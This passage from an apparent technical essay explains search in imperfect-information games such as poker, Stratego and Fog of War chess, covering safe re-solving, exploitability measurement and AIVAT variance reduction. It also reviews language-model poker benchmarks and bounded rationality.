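where the three terms are player 1's average winnings against rock, paper and scissors. V is −1 if player 1 always plays rock, and reaches its maximum of 0 only when all three probabilities are 1/3. A one-move search that used V would therefore find the equilibrium.

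*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) uses a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win counts double if either player chose scissors. In equilibrium, each player now chooses rock 40 per cent of the time, paper 40 per cent and scissors 20 per cent. Every option is still worth 0 against an equilibrium opponent, so a chess-style search could not distinguish this game from the ordinary one. But a player's worst-case expected payoff, as a function of the probabilities r, p and s of choosing rock, paper and scissors, changes to min(p − 2s, 2s − r, 2r − 2p), which is highest at the new equilibrium.

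In poker both players have hidden cards, so the value of a position depends on both players' ranges. The right strategy can also depend on parts of the game that the players can no longer reach. *Coin Toss*, a small game from *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2017), illustrates this. Player 1 sees how a coin landed and either sells it or plays on. If player 1 plays on, player 2 guesses which side it landed on, winning a point if right and losing one if wrong.

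Suppose selling is worth 0.5 to player 1 if the coin shows heads and −0.5 if it shows tails. Player 2 should then guess heads a quarter of the time, which makes playing on worth the same to player 1 as selling, whichever side the coin shows. If the two selling prices were swapped, player 2 should guess heads three-quarters of the time. How player 2 should guess therefore depends on the selling prices, even though player 2 guesses only when player 1 has not sold.

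### A constraint that makes re-solving safe

Suppose player 2 has computed an equilibrium for *Coin Toss* but has not stored the guessing strategy, and tries to recompute it after player 1 plays on. In equilibrium, player 1 plays on equally often with heads and tails, so Bayes' rule gives each side a probability of 1/2, and every guessing strategy looks equally good. But if player 2 always guesses heads, player 1 can sell for 0.5 when the coin lands heads and play on to win 1 when it lands tails. Player 1 then wins 0.75 per round on average, instead of 0 in equilibrium.

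Player 2 can prevent this by storing two limits from the original solution. Playing on should be worth at most 0.5 to player 1 if the coin shows heads, and at most −0.5 if it shows tails. If player 2 guesses heads with probability *q*, playing on is worth 1 − 2*q* with heads and 2*q* − 1 with tails. The first limit requires *q* to be at least 1/4, and the second at most 1/4. Player 2 can therefore recover the strategy exactly from the two limits, without any belief about which side the coin shows.

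A poker program can impose the same limits by adding an imaginary decision for the opponent at the start of the part it is solving. With each possible hand, the opponent either accepts the hand's stored value or plays on. If a strategy gave some hand more than its stored value, the opponent would play on with it, and the algorithm would adjust the strategy to prevent the gain. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) calls this construction a resolving gadget.

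### DeepStack

DeepStack, the heads-up no-limit program by Moravčík and colleagues, re-solves the game in this way at every decision. Between decisions it stores only its own range and one value for each hand the opponent might hold. When it has to act, it goes through four steps:

1. It builds a small game tree from the current position, with a few bet sizes for each player. Early in the hand, the tree extends only a few moves ahead.
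2. It runs a form of counterfactual regret minimisation on this tree, with the imaginary decision at the start. On each iteration, the current strategies imply a range for each player at the edge of the tree. A neural network takes these ranges, the pot and the shared cards, and estimates what every possible hand is worth to each player.
3. It chooses an action at random, using the probabilities that the solution gives for the hand it really holds.
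4. It updates its own range by Bayes' rule, replaces the opponent's stored values with those that the solution gives after the chosen action, and discards the rest of the solution.

When a shared card appears, DeepStack removes impossible hands from its range and looks up the opponent's new values in its last solution. When the opponent acts, the stored range and values stay the same, because the values already limit what the opponent could gain from any action. The next tree starts from the opponent's actual bet, so DeepStack does not have to round that bet to a size in an abstraction.

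The network plays the role of V in rock-paper-scissors. Moravčík and colleagues first trained a turn network on 10 million positions with random ranges, cards and pots, each solved with only pot-sized and all-in bets allowed. They then solved a million flop positions, using the turn network to estimate the later values, and trained a flop network on the results. Errors in the turn network could therefore carry over into the flop network.

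In late 2016, DeepStack played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals from 17 countries. It won 492 mbb/g, or 486 after a statistical correction for luck. Only eleven players completed the 3,000 hands asked of them. DeepStack won an estimated 394 mbb/g against these players and beat ten of them by a statistically significant margin. Brown and Sandholm (2017) point out that the professionals did not specialise in two-player no-limit poker.

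### What the later programs changed

Libratus, Brown and Sandholm's program for the same game, starts with a precomputed strategy for the whole game, which is very detailed for the first two betting rounds. From the turn onwards, it solves the rest of the hand during play, without grouping similar hands together. Because it solves all the way to the end of the hand, it needs no network to estimate values. It takes the limits on the opponent's hands from the precomputed strategy. Overnight, Libratus also computed replies to bet sizes that its human opponents had often used but its precomputed strategy lacked.

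Libratus relaxes the limits for hands that the opponent should already have folded. A seven and a two of different suits make such a poor hand that an opponent who still holds them has already made a costly mistake. Libratus can let an opponent with that hand gain a little, provided the gain is smaller than the loss from the mistake, in order to defend better against more likely hands.

Pluribus, a 2019 program for six-player no-limit hold'em, searches to a limited depth without a value network. Where the search stops, each player chooses one of four strategies for the rest of the hand. One is the precomputed strategy, and the other three are versions of it that fold, call or raise more often. This choice lets the simulated opponents punish an unbalanced strategy, much as a rock-paper-scissors player punishes constant rock by switching to paper.

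ReBeL, the program by Brown and colleagues, trains its value network through self-play, using ranges that arise in play instead of random ones. In a simplified hold'em game with betting only on the turn and river, a network trained on random ranges learned nothing useful. DeepStack had used expert knowledge of poker to help avoid this problem.

ReBeL also achieves safety without the imaginary decision. It stops its solving algorithm at a random iteration and carries forward the ranges from that iteration. Any one search may produce an unbalanced strategy, such as always playing rock in rock-paper-scissors, but the random stopping point brings the average strategy over many searches close to an equilibrium.

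*Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021) extended the approach to chess, Go and *Scotland Yard*, a board game in which detectives hunt a player whose location is usually hidden. The program starts with a small tree and expands it towards the moves that look most relevant. It won 55 per cent of its *Scotland Yard* games against the best earlier program, even when that program ran 10 million simulations per search. In Go, it won only two of 400 games against AlphaZero, a program designed for games without hidden information.

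| Program | Opponents | Hands | Win rate (mbb/g) | Standard error | Computing used in preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack | 33 professionals | 44,852 | 486 | Under 25 | Solutions to 11 million training positions |
| Libratus | Four heads-up specialists | 120,000 | 147 | 39 | About 15 million core hours |
| Pluribus | Five professionals at a time | 10,000 | 48 | 25 | 12,400 core hours |
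| ReBeL | Dong Kim, a heads-up specialist | 7,500 | 165 | 69 | Up to 1,024 graphics processors to generate data |
| Student of Games | Slumbot, a program | 3.1 million | 7 | About 1.5 | For chess and Go, roughly 3,500 specialised Google chips |

The figure for Libratus comes from Carnegie Mellon University, where Brown and Sandholm built the program. Libratus also used 1,400 processor cores during play, while Pluribus used 28. Brown and Sandholm estimate that computing Pluribus's strategy in advance would have cost about $144 at 2019 cloud prices.

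The win rates cannot be used to rank the programs, because the opponents differed. The closest comparison is through Dong Kim, who played both Libratus and ReBeL. He lost to Libratus by 29 mbb/g, with a standard error of about 78, and to ReBeL by 136 mbb/g more. The standard error of that difference is about 104, so luck could easily account for it. ReBeL also beat Slumbot by 45 mbb/g, while Student of Games beat it by 7, which suggests that Student of Games, the more general method, gave up some strength at poker.

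### What six players take away

When two players have opposite interests, theorems bound how much these searches can lose. If every value Libratus stores is correct to within Δ, re-solving produces a strategy whose exploitability is at most 2Δ above that of the best strategy with the same earlier play. Brown et al. and Schmid et al. prove that their programs approach an equilibrium as the value network's errors shrink and the number of solving iterations grows. These theorems don't give a useful numerical bound for hold'em, because nobody can check the network's error on every possible pair of ranges.

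With six players, even unlimited computation would not restore the guarantee. Counterfactual regret minimisation may not converge to an equilibrium, and an equilibrium strategy may not protect the player who uses it, as in the three-player coin game described earlier.

Some weaker results still hold. Over many iterations of self-play, each player does about as well on average as the best single fixed strategy would have done against the same opponents. The algorithm also learns to avoid an action if another is better no matter what the other players do. Neither result limits how much Pluribus could lose to five real opponents, so Brown and Sandholm judge it by its match results.

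Those results are good but not overwhelming. The 48 mbb/g in the table is statistically significant in Brown and Sandholm's one-sided test (p = 0.028), but it would narrowly miss the usual threshold in a two-sided test. In a separate experiment, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. The program won 32 mbb/g, with a standard error of 15, which makes it less likely that luck explains the first result.

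### How Bayesian is the result?

The program updates its own range exactly, because it has the probability of each action it would have taken with each hand. Bayes' rule then gives the range that a fully informed opponent should assign to it. This range is needed to keep the program's bets balanced between strong and weak hands.

The opponent's range is harder to work out because the program does not know the opponent's strategy. Brown and colleagues explain their approach with an imaginary game in which two players are each dealt one card from a 52-card deck, but only a referee sees the cards. On each turn, the player announces the probabilities of folding, calling and raising with every possible card, and the referee picks an action using the probabilities for the actual card. Everyone can then update both ranges by Bayes' rule. Neither player has private information, so 104 probabilities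 and the public betting describe the whole position.

The imaginary game is equivalent to the real one if both players know each other's strategies. Since a real opponent doesn't reveal their strategy, ReBeL uses the one it has computed for the opponent's position. Pluribus also begins each search with ranges based on its own computed strategies. The resulting posterior is correct if the opponent plays as the program would. In Kuhn poker, such a program would calculate a 3/4 chance of a king after every bet, even against someone who had not bluffed in a thousand hands.

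DeepStack does not need this assumption when it re-solves, because it never stores a range for the opponent. The imaginary decision lets the opponent hold whatever mixture of hands is worst for DeepStack, within the stored limits. This is closer to the worst-case planning of infra-Bayesianism than to averaging over a posterior. An exact Bayesian player would learn from a thousand hands without a bluff, but DeepStack would play the next hand as if it were the first against that opponent.

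Acting on an assumed range can still work well. In tests on smaller poker games, Brown and Sandholm re-solved the last betting round with and without the safety constraint. Re-solving with the constraint cut exploitability by more than a factor of four in every game. The unsafe method, which omits the constraint, cut it even further in one game but raised it to nearly ten times its original level in another. Libratus still uses the unsafe method once per hand, when play first reaches the turn, because it often performs well and needs less preparation.

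Kubicek and colleagues found a similar trade-off with neural networks that keep training during play. They compared the resolving gadget with a "Bayesian" gadget, which assumes both players have followed the program's original strategy so far. In small games such as Leduc hold'em, both methods made weak strategies much less exploitable, and the resolving gadget did best. It slightly worsened the strongest strategies in Leduc and one other game, probably because of sampling noise and too little time to converge. In larger games, where they could only play the programs against each other, the Bayesian gadget often won more, but the original strategy was not designed to exploit that gadget's assumption.

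They also found a way to limit the damage from a wrong assumption, which is to penalise the program for moving far from its original strategy. If the original strategies are exploitable by ε and the penalty has weight η, re-solving a whole game this way gives an exploitability of at most

ε + R√(4ε/η)

where R is the largest payoff. With R = 1, ε = 0.01 and η = 1, the bound is 0.21, so it rules out a disaster but would allow a good strategy to become much worse. It does not cover the whole game when the program re-solves only a part of it.

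### Games with far more hidden states

Range-based search works in hold'em partly because a player has only 1,326 possible hands. The value network needs an input for each hand, or group of similar hands, and the solving algorithm needs a value for each. Student of Games also has to list every private situation that the public information allows. In the board game Stratego, each player can secretly arrange 40 pieces in more than 10^33 ways, so no program could store a range.

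Ataraxos, the Stratego program in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, samples arrangements instead. As in the dou dizhu program, a neural network trained on self-play predicts the hidden pieces one at a time. For each move it considers, Ataraxos plays out continuations from the sampled arrangements, using its own strategy for both sides, and averages the estimated results. It then shifts some probability towards the moves with the best averages.

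Ataraxos avoids the failure of chess-style search because this shift is small. Suppose a program's strategy for rock-paper-scissors is 1/3 each, and sampling error makes rock appear to be worth 0.1 and the others 0. A chess-style program would always play rock and could lose a point per round. A simplified version of Ataraxos's update multiplies each probability by e raised to the power of the estimated value, then rescales. This raises the probability of rock only to about 0.356, so the program can lose an average of at most about 0.034 points per round.

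In 2025, the program Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most successful Stratego player in history, and won 15, drew four and lost one. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses and knew it would not adapt to him. Training the strategy took one week on 16 graphics processors, and the whole system cost a few thousand dollars. An earlier industry project had used about 500 times as much computation without reaching the level of the best humans.

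Ataraxos makes the same substitution as ReBeL, predicting how the hidden pieces would be arranged if the opponent played like Ataraxos. Its search makes a single small update, which limits how much more exploitable the strategy can become but does not guarantee an improvement. In the large games that Kubicek and colleagues tested, both of their gadgets gained more than a one-step update of this kind, though the tests did not include play against Ataraxos itself.

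Re-solving is harder in Fog of War chess, in which players see only the squares their pieces can move to. To re-solve safely, a program has to include every position that either player might consider possible, every position the opponent might think the player considers possible, and so on. In heads-up hold'em, this amounts to at most 1.6 million combinations of hands. Zhang and Sandholm (2025), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, calculate that it can reach 10^18 positions in Fog of War chess.

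Their program, Obscuro, follows only part of the chain. It keeps a list of the positions consistent with what it has seen, usually up to a million, and samples at most a few hundred for its search. It drops a position from the search tree if it knows that the opponent knows that Obscuro has ruled the position out. This gives up the safety guarantee, because a dropped position can still affect the best strategy. At the edge of the tree, Obscuro uses an ordinary chess engine that assumes both players can see the whole board, so Obscuro accounts for hidden information only within the tree. Even so, it scored 85 per cent over 1,000 games against the previous best program and beat the top-ranked human.

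Some recent programs reach this level without any search during play. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a single neural network trained to play Generals.io, a real-time strategy game in which most of the map is hidden. After seven days of self-play on four graphics processors, the network beat the two strongest human players, one by 189 games to 67 and the other by 32 to 18.

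## Judging whether an approximation is good enough

The evidence for most of the search programs is their win rate against particular opponents. Exploitability is a stricter measure because it depends on how a strategy performs against the opponent best able to beat it.

### Computing exploitability

To measure a strategy's exploitability, a program fixes the strategy and computes the opponent's best response to it. Only the opponent still has choices to make, so the program can work backwards from the end of the hand. At each of the opponent's information sets, it weights every hand the fixed player could hold by the chance of reaching that point with that hand, then picks the action with the highest average payoff for the opponent.

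In the earlier Kuhn poker example, player 2 follows the equilibrium strategy except that they never bluff with the jack. Player 1's best response is as follows.

| Player 1's card | Best action | Average payoff in chips |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | Pass, then fold to a bet | −1 |
| Queen | Pass, then fold to a bet | 0 |
| King | Bet | 7/6 |

When player 1 holds the king, a bet wins 1 chip from a jack, which folds, and an average of 4/3 chips from a queen, which calls one time in three. The three cards are equally likely, so player 1 wins an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand. That is 1/9 of a chip above the value of the game, and the difference is player 2's exploitability. Against an equilibrium player 1, however, player 2 loses nothing by never bluffing, so a match between those two would not reveal the flaw, however long it lasted.

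In 2011 Johanson and three colleagues made this calculation practical for limit hold'em. Their program goes through the public bets and shared cards, and at each point handles all possible private hands together. At a showdown, comparing each of one player's 1,081 possible hands with each of the other's 990 would take about a million steps. If the program first sorts the hands by strength, it can keep a running total of the probability of weaker hands and get the same answer in a few thousand steps, with a small correction for hands that share a card.

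No-limit hold'em is still too large for researchers to calculate exploitability exactly. But what any one opponent can win is a lower bound on exploitability, so they can build an opponent that looks for weaknesses. Lisý and Bowling's local best response tracks the program's range exactly, assumes that both players will check or call after its next action, and takes the action that earns the most on that assumption. Moravčík and colleagues report that it won over 3,000 mbb/g from leading programs built on abstractions, including a version of Slumbot. Those programs would have lost a quarter as much by folding every hand. The method found no way to beat DeepStack, though a stronger opponent might find one.

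### Why match results mislead

Cepheus, a near-perfect strategy for limit hold'em, allowed Bowling and colleagues to compare the two measures on a decade of programs, nearly all from the University of Alberta. Cepheus played a million deals against most of them, and each deal was played twice with the hands swapped so that both sides held the same cards.

| Program | Year | Loss to a best response (mbb/g) | Loss to Cepheus (mbb/g) |
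|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 2003 | Too slow to compute | 74.9 ± 23.7 |
| Hyperborean 2007 | 2007 | 298.1 | 27.4 ± 2.9 |
| Polaris 2007 | 2007 | 275.9 | 26.2 ± 3.0 |
| Hyperborean 2008 | 2008 | 266.8 | 22.5 ± 2.7 |
| Polaris 2008 | 2008 | 235.3 | 22.2 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 2009 | 440.8 | 18.9 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 2010 | 135.4 | 10.8 ± 2.5 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 2011 | 106.0 | 8.0 ± 2.4 |
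| CFR-BR | 2012 | 37.1 | 9.2 ± 2.6 |
| Cepheus | 2014 | 0.986 | 0 |

Hyperborean 2009 had the best result against Cepheus of any program up to that time, losing only 18.9 mbb/g. But a worst-case opponent could have won 440.8 mbb/g from it, more than from any other program in the table whose exploitability is known. Its designers had solved an abstract game in separate fragments, which let them use a much finer abstraction. This improved its play against ordinary opponents, but the method gave no guarantee against an opponent who looked for weaknesses where the fragments met.

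CFR-BR used the same abstract game as Hyperborean 2011, but its algorithm searched for the strategy in that game that was least exploitable in real hold'em. Its exploitability was about a third of Hyperborean's, yet it did no better against Cepheus.

Match results are also noisy. A single game of limit hold'em has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, or 5,000 mbb, so the average over 100,000 games has a standard error of 5,000/√100,000, or 15.8 mbb/g, and a 95 per cent interval of about 31 mbb/g either way. Every loss to Cepheus in the table except PsOpti4's is smaller than that. Distinguishing a loss of 18.9 mbb/g from zero would take about 270,000 ordinary games. Playing each deal twice reduces the noise a lot. The margins in the table are mostly below 3 mbb/g, whereas two million independent games would have a margin of about 7.

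Results against humans are also hard to judge because players reach the top of a ranking partly by luck. After Cepheus went online in 2015, visitors played more than 3.5 million games against it. Bowling and colleagues took the 821 usernames with at least 500 games, ranked them on half of their games, and measured their win rates on the other half. Cepheus won 225 mbb/g from the lowest fifth and 87 from the highest. A player's result over 500 games has a margin of about 440 mbb/g, so ranking players and measuring their win rates on the same games would have made the best players look much stronger than they were.

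### Removing luck from the score

In 2015 a no-limit poker program called Claudico lost to four professionals by more than 90 mbb/g over 80,000 hands, but the result was only on the edge of statistical significance. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) introduced a way to measure performance more precisely from the same number of hands. The method adjusts each result for luck, using rough estimates of what each card and action is worth.

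Suppose a program estimates that a king in Kuhn poker is worth 1 chip, a queen 0 and a jack −1. These estimates average to zero over the deal, so subtracting the estimate for the program's card from its result in each hand doesn't change its long-run average. The subtraction brings individual results closer together, because a 1-chip win with a king and a 1-chip loss with a jack both become 0. Bad estimates leave more noise but don't bias the average. AIVAT also corrects for the program's own random choices in this way, since the probability of each choice is known.

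AIVAT also averages over the cards the program might have held. Suppose the program is player 1 and bets every king, one jack in three, and no queens. It bets, and player 2 calls with a queen. The program wins 2 chips if it has the king and loses 2 if it has the jack, and the king is three times as likely as the jack. Player 2 could not see the program's card, so they would have called equally often in either case. AIVAT therefore records the average, a gain of 1 chip, whichever card the program held.

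When a weak no-limit program played itself, AIVAT reduced the standard deviation from 25.96 chips per hand to 8.10, or from about 13 big blinds to 4, so a match needs about a tenth as many hands for the same precision. The improvement depends on how accurate the guesses are. In Leduc hold'em with near-perfect guesses, the deviation fell from 3.51 chips to 0.006. When one side played an equilibrium and the other called or raised at random, the same guesses reduced it only from 5.76 to 1.44.

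Researchers have to fix these guesses before they see the results. In *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) showed why by fitting the guesses to 10,000 hands that Pluribus played against professionals. This made all 14 players appear to win more than 2,000 mbb/g, which is impossible in a game where one player's gain is another's loss. They could also produce overwhelming statistical evidence that any chosen player had won, or that the same player had lost. They stress that the published Pluribus result is sound, although it depends on the adjustment for luck, without which Pluribus lost chips.

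AIVAT gives a more precise win rate against the opponent that was at the table. It provides no evidence about a worst-case opponent.

### Language models at the table

Large language models can play poker from a written description of the hand, without training for the game. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen of them against GTO Wizard AI, a program that computes a near-equilibrium strategy as it plays. GTO Wizard AI had beaten Slumbot, the winner of the last Annual Computer Poker Competition, by 194 mbb/g. Each model played 5,000 hands of heads-up no-limit hold'em with AIVAT scoring, and had no tools or record of earlier hands.

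In *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) gave some models written help against the same opponent. Before each decision, ordinary code classifies the shared cards, the player's hand and the betting so far. It selects the relevant advice from a library written by experienced players and limits the model to a short list of reasonable actions. The code never uses a solver. They also tested the rules without a language model by always taking the first action on the list.

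| Player | Help | Result against GTO Wizard AI (mbb/g) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Written skills | −57 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Written skills | −80 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Written skills | −87 |
| The rules alone | No language model | −132 |
| GPT-5.5 | None | −132 |
| GPT-5.3 | None | −160 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | −170 |
| GPT-5.4 | None | −178 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None | −204 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | None | −308 |
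| A player who always folds | None | −646 |
| GPT-4 | None | −1,362 |

Bare models have improved quickly. GPT-4, from 2023, did worse than folding every hand, while the best models of spring 2026 lost about as much as Slumbot or slightly less. Some of their remaining mistakes are basic. GPT-5.3 misread whether its cards were the same suit about 2 per cent of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 once described its hand as a king and a queen with no pair when it had three fours.

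The written skills reduced losses by half or more, but much of the improvement came from the rules, which did as well alone as GPT-5.5 did without help. GPT-5.5 with the skills beat the rules alone by 75 ± 28 mbb/g (using the standard errors that Li and colleagues report), which is good evidence that the model added something. The corresponding gains for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 are 52 ± 35 and 45 ± 67, which could be luck. Small differences between neighbouring rows are also unreliable, since the margin for Opus 4.6 without the skills is 86 mbb/g in one paper and 44 in the other.

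The models with written skills did better than Slumbot against one near-equilibrium opponent, but this doesn't show that they are harder to exploit. Provost and colleagues point out that their benchmark detects actions that lose money against equilibrium play, but not actions chosen with the wrong frequency, such as player 2's missing bluffs in Kuhn poker. The models without written skills probably make many such errors, because they rarely vary their play with a given hand. For example, GPT-5.3 re-raises before the flop only with its very best hands, so an opponent who noticed could fold nearly every hand in response.

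Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, tested eight older language models without help at Leduc and limit hold'em, and all eight lost to equilibrium-based programs. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, to request a solver's action and the odds before each decision, which cut its loss to the CFR+ strategy in Leduc from 68.5 chips to 3. When they instead trained the same model on expert reasoning and the solver's regrets, without access to the solver during play, it lost 34 chips.

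Each of these results comes from only 100 games. Burch and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 3.5 chips per game in Leduc, which implies a standard error of about 35 chips for each total, or somewhat less because Dai and colleagues played each deal twice. The improvement from −68.5 to −3 is therefore suggestive, and a loss of 3 is consistent with a real loss several times as large. The test also mainly measures the solver's strategy, since the model's main job is to call the solver correctly and copy its answer.

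A benchmark with a fixed opponent cannot test whether a model adapts. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes Kaggle's platform for matches between language models. The platform gives each model the full record of up to 100 hands against the same opponent. It also reveals both players' cards after every hand, even after a fold, which removes the main obstacle to learning how an opponent plays. Each pair of models plays 20,000 hands, with every deal played twice.

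In *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026) rate models on their results in ten games on the platform, including no-limit hold'em. They estimate each model's strength from its wins, losses and draws against the other models, and set the weakest model's rating to zero. Because these ratings only compare models with each other, they don't measure how far any model is from equilibrium.

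### Do the models act on what they say they believe?

An exact Bayesian player's action follows from its beliefs, but Dai and colleagues found that a language model's action could contradict its reasoning. In one hand, Qwen2.5-3B reasoned correctly that a ten and a three were weak and that it should fold, then raised. The researchers had GPT-4.1-mini score how well actions matched the reasoning, from 0 to 2. The averages ranged from 1.53 to 1.88, but each came from only 20 samples, and GPT-4.1-mini was also one of the models under test.

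Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, used calculations instead of a judge to evaluate models' beliefs and actions. They tested three open-weight models with 12 to 14 billion parameters on five small games, including Kuhn and Leduc poker. At every decision, they asked the model for an action, then separately for the probability of each thing the opponent might be hiding. They compared this stated belief with the exact posterior against an equilibrium opponent, and checked whether the action was a best response to the stated belief.

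Error here means the amount of probability that would have to move to make a belief correct. In the Kuhn example where a bet raises the chance of a king from 1/2 to 3/4, a player who ignored the bet would have an error of 0.25. The models' average errors were between 0.25 and 0.29. These were smaller than the errors from giving every possibility equal probability, but larger than the errors of 0.17 to 0.23 from starting with the correct odds and never updating them.

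The models' actions were best responses to their stated beliefs 39 to 53 per cent of the time, compared with 36 to 38 per cent for random actions. Some of the agreement was accidental, because the models often took the same action regardless of the situation. Where they usually responded to the situation, Qwen exceeded chance by 19 percentage points and Mistral by 17, while OLMo fell 4 points below it.

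The mismatch does not prove that the models ignore their beliefs. The question about beliefs described an opponent who could not be exploited, but the question about actions did not describe the opponent, so a model's two answers might have been about different opponents. This is less likely to explain the whole mismatch, because Sobotka and colleagues found a similar one using beliefs they decoded from inside the networks.

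Training can strengthen the link. *EpiAgent* (2026) describes a model with 3 billion parameters that guesses the opponent's style of play, then chooses an action based on that guess. The model played a five-round version of Kuhn poker in which each player had one of four assigned styles. In training, it played against itself and earned a reward when its guess helped predict what happened next. The researchers then replaced its guesses during play.

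| Source of the guess | Average reward, first seat | Average reward, second seat |
|---|---|---|
| Random style | 0.049 | 0.091 |
| The model's own guess | 0.181 | 0.172 |
| The opponent's true style | 0.232 | 0.195 |

Only the guess changed, so the model must have been using it. Its own guesses gave it about three-quarters of the benefit of knowing the opponent's true style. The belief is about which of four styles the opponent plays, so it is a tiny version of the opponent model that an exact Bayesian player would need.

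### Satisficing and the cost of thinking

These measurements show how far a program falls short of perfect play, but not how large a shortfall is acceptable. Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of artificial intelligence, proposed one standard in the 1950s. In his method, which he called satisficing, a bounded agent sets an aspiration level, looks at its options one at a time, and takes the first that meets the level. The agent raises the level if such options are easy to find and lowers it if they are hard to find.

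Bowling and colleagues used a standard of this kind when they solved limit hold'em. They aimed for an exploitability below 1 milli-big-blind per game because nobody could reliably detect a smaller flaw in a lifetime of play, and they stopped once they reached it. Satisficing works less well when there is no natural threshold. For example, a player who takes the first action with a positive expected payoff will often call when a raise would earn far more.

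The statistician I. J. Good gave a more exact rule in *Twenty-Seven Principles of Rationality* (1971). He defined type I rationality as maximising expected payoff as if thinking took no time or effort. Type II rationality subtracts the value of that time and effort from the payoff. Under this rule, an agent should keep calculating only while the expected improvement in its decision is worth more than the extra time.

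As a rough example, GPT-5.3 lost 182 mbb/g at its high reasoning setting and 160 at its extra-high setting, while the bill for 5,000 hands rose from $288 to $1,041. The extra reasoning cost about 15 cents per hand and saved 0.022 big blinds. If that saving is real, the extra reasoning is worth paying for only when the big blind is more than about $7. But the difference is well within the margins of error, so the extra reasoning might not be worth anything.

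### Is another simulation worth running?

Suppose a program has to call or fold on the river. It estimates a probability of 0.4 that calling would earn 1 big blind more than folding, and 0.6 that it would earn 1 less. If it acts on this estimate, it folds. It could first run a one-second simulation that identifies the better action 80 per cent of the time.

The simulation favours calling with probability 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44. In that case, the probability that calling is better rises to 0.32/0.44, or 0.73, and calling gains 0.45 big blinds on average. If the simulation favours folding, the program folds, as it would have without the simulation. The simulation is therefore worth 0.44 × 0.45, or 0.20 big blinds.

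Suppose one second of computing costs 0.06 big blinds, because the program could be using it on another hand. The first simulation is clearly worthwhile. If it favours calling, a second independent simulation is worth a further 0.07 big blinds, because it might prevent a bad call. If the first favours folding, the program should stop, because even a second result that favoured calling would only bring the probability back to 0.4, and the program would still fold.

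Considering only one more simulation at a time can make the program stop too early. If each simulation costs only 0.03 big blinds, one more after an unfavourable result still cannot change the decision, but two favourable results in a row would. Running up to two more is worth 0.057 big blinds and costs 0.039 on average, since the program can stop if the first is unfavourable. Planning further ahead improves decisions about when to stop, but the planning also takes time.

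In *One and Done?* (2014), Vul, Goodman and colleagues applied similar reasoning to people, who often seem to decide after imagining only one or two possibilities. They found that when imagining each possibility takes time, making many quick decisions based on very few possibilities can bring more reward in the long run than making fewer careful ones.

### The best program for a given machine

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian moved the question from single decisions to whole programs in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). For a machine M and a class of environments E, the best program is

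l* = argmax_l V(l, M, E)

where *l* ranges over every program that M can run, and V is the average payoff from running it. An agent is bounded-optimal if it runs this program. The time it spends thinking needs no separate price, because a slow program acts late and V already reflects the consequences.

A bounded-optimal program does as well as any program can on its machine, but it can still be far from perfect. Suppose a machine plays second in Kuhn poker against an opponent who learns its strategy. The machine has no source of random numbers, so it must always play each card the same way. Its best programs lose 1/6 of a chip per hand, whereas an equilibrium strategy would win 1/18. One of these programs never bluffs and always folds the queen, which the opponent can exploit.

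Finding the best program is usually hopeless, and a slightly faster processor could change which program is best. Russell and Subramanian therefore also define a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets this standard if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it would do at least as well as the best program does on the original machine in all sufficiently complex environments.

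This standard makes some design problems manageable. Suppose a program doesn't know when it will have to act, but its method must be given a time limit in advance. The program can run the method for 1 second, then 2, then 4, and so on, and keep the latest finished answer. If it has to act just before 15 seconds, that answer comes from the 4-second run. In general, a machine four times as fast makes up for not knowing the deadline.

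### Objections

The first objection is that deciding how much to compute itself takes computation. If the program in the river example has to calculate whether a simulation is worthwhile, it should first calculate whether that calculation is worthwhile, and so on without end.

An agent can stop the regress with a rule that it does not re-examine. A poker program's developers, for example, can test different numbers of iterations and fix one before the match. Such a rule can be better than none even if it isn't optimal. Bounded optimality goes further, because the agent doesn't have to choose its own program. But someone still has to find that program, which can be much harder than playing the game. Russell and Subramanian could prove optimality only for simple cases, such as a machine that sorts mail on a moving belt. For poker, bounded optimality is more useful for comparing programs than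 for finding the best one.

Another objection is that the best program depends on an environment that the agent does not know. In the table of past programs, for example, Hyperborean 2009 did better than Hyperborean 2007 against Cepheus but would have done much worse against a worst-case opponent. To judge which program was better without knowing the opponent, someone would need a probability for each possible opponent, which is the prior over strategies that no bounded agent can handle in full.

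Designers can explicitly choose the class of environments in which they judge an approximation. In heads-up poker, they can prepare for the worst-case opponent, which requires no prior, or use a small portfolio of counter-strategies and learn which one works. Both approaches still depend on the chosen class. With three or more players, equilibrium play does not protect against the worst-case opponent, so the judgement about likely opponents matters more.

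### Can a bounded agent be Bayesian?

An exact Bayesian agent would never run the river simulation. The value of calling follows from the rules and the program's model of the opponent, so an agent that knew all the consequences of its beliefs would already know it. The program assigned a probability of 0.4 to something it could in principle have calculated. Its beliefs are therefore incoherent under the standard axioms, which require probability 1 for every logical truth.

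In *Bayesianism for Non-Ideal Agents*, Mattias Skipper and Jens Christian Bjerring keep the laws of probability but require an agent's probabilities to respect only the logical consequences that it could work out with its limited resources. On this view, the program may be uncertain about the result of a long calculation, but it should not contradict itself about an easy one.

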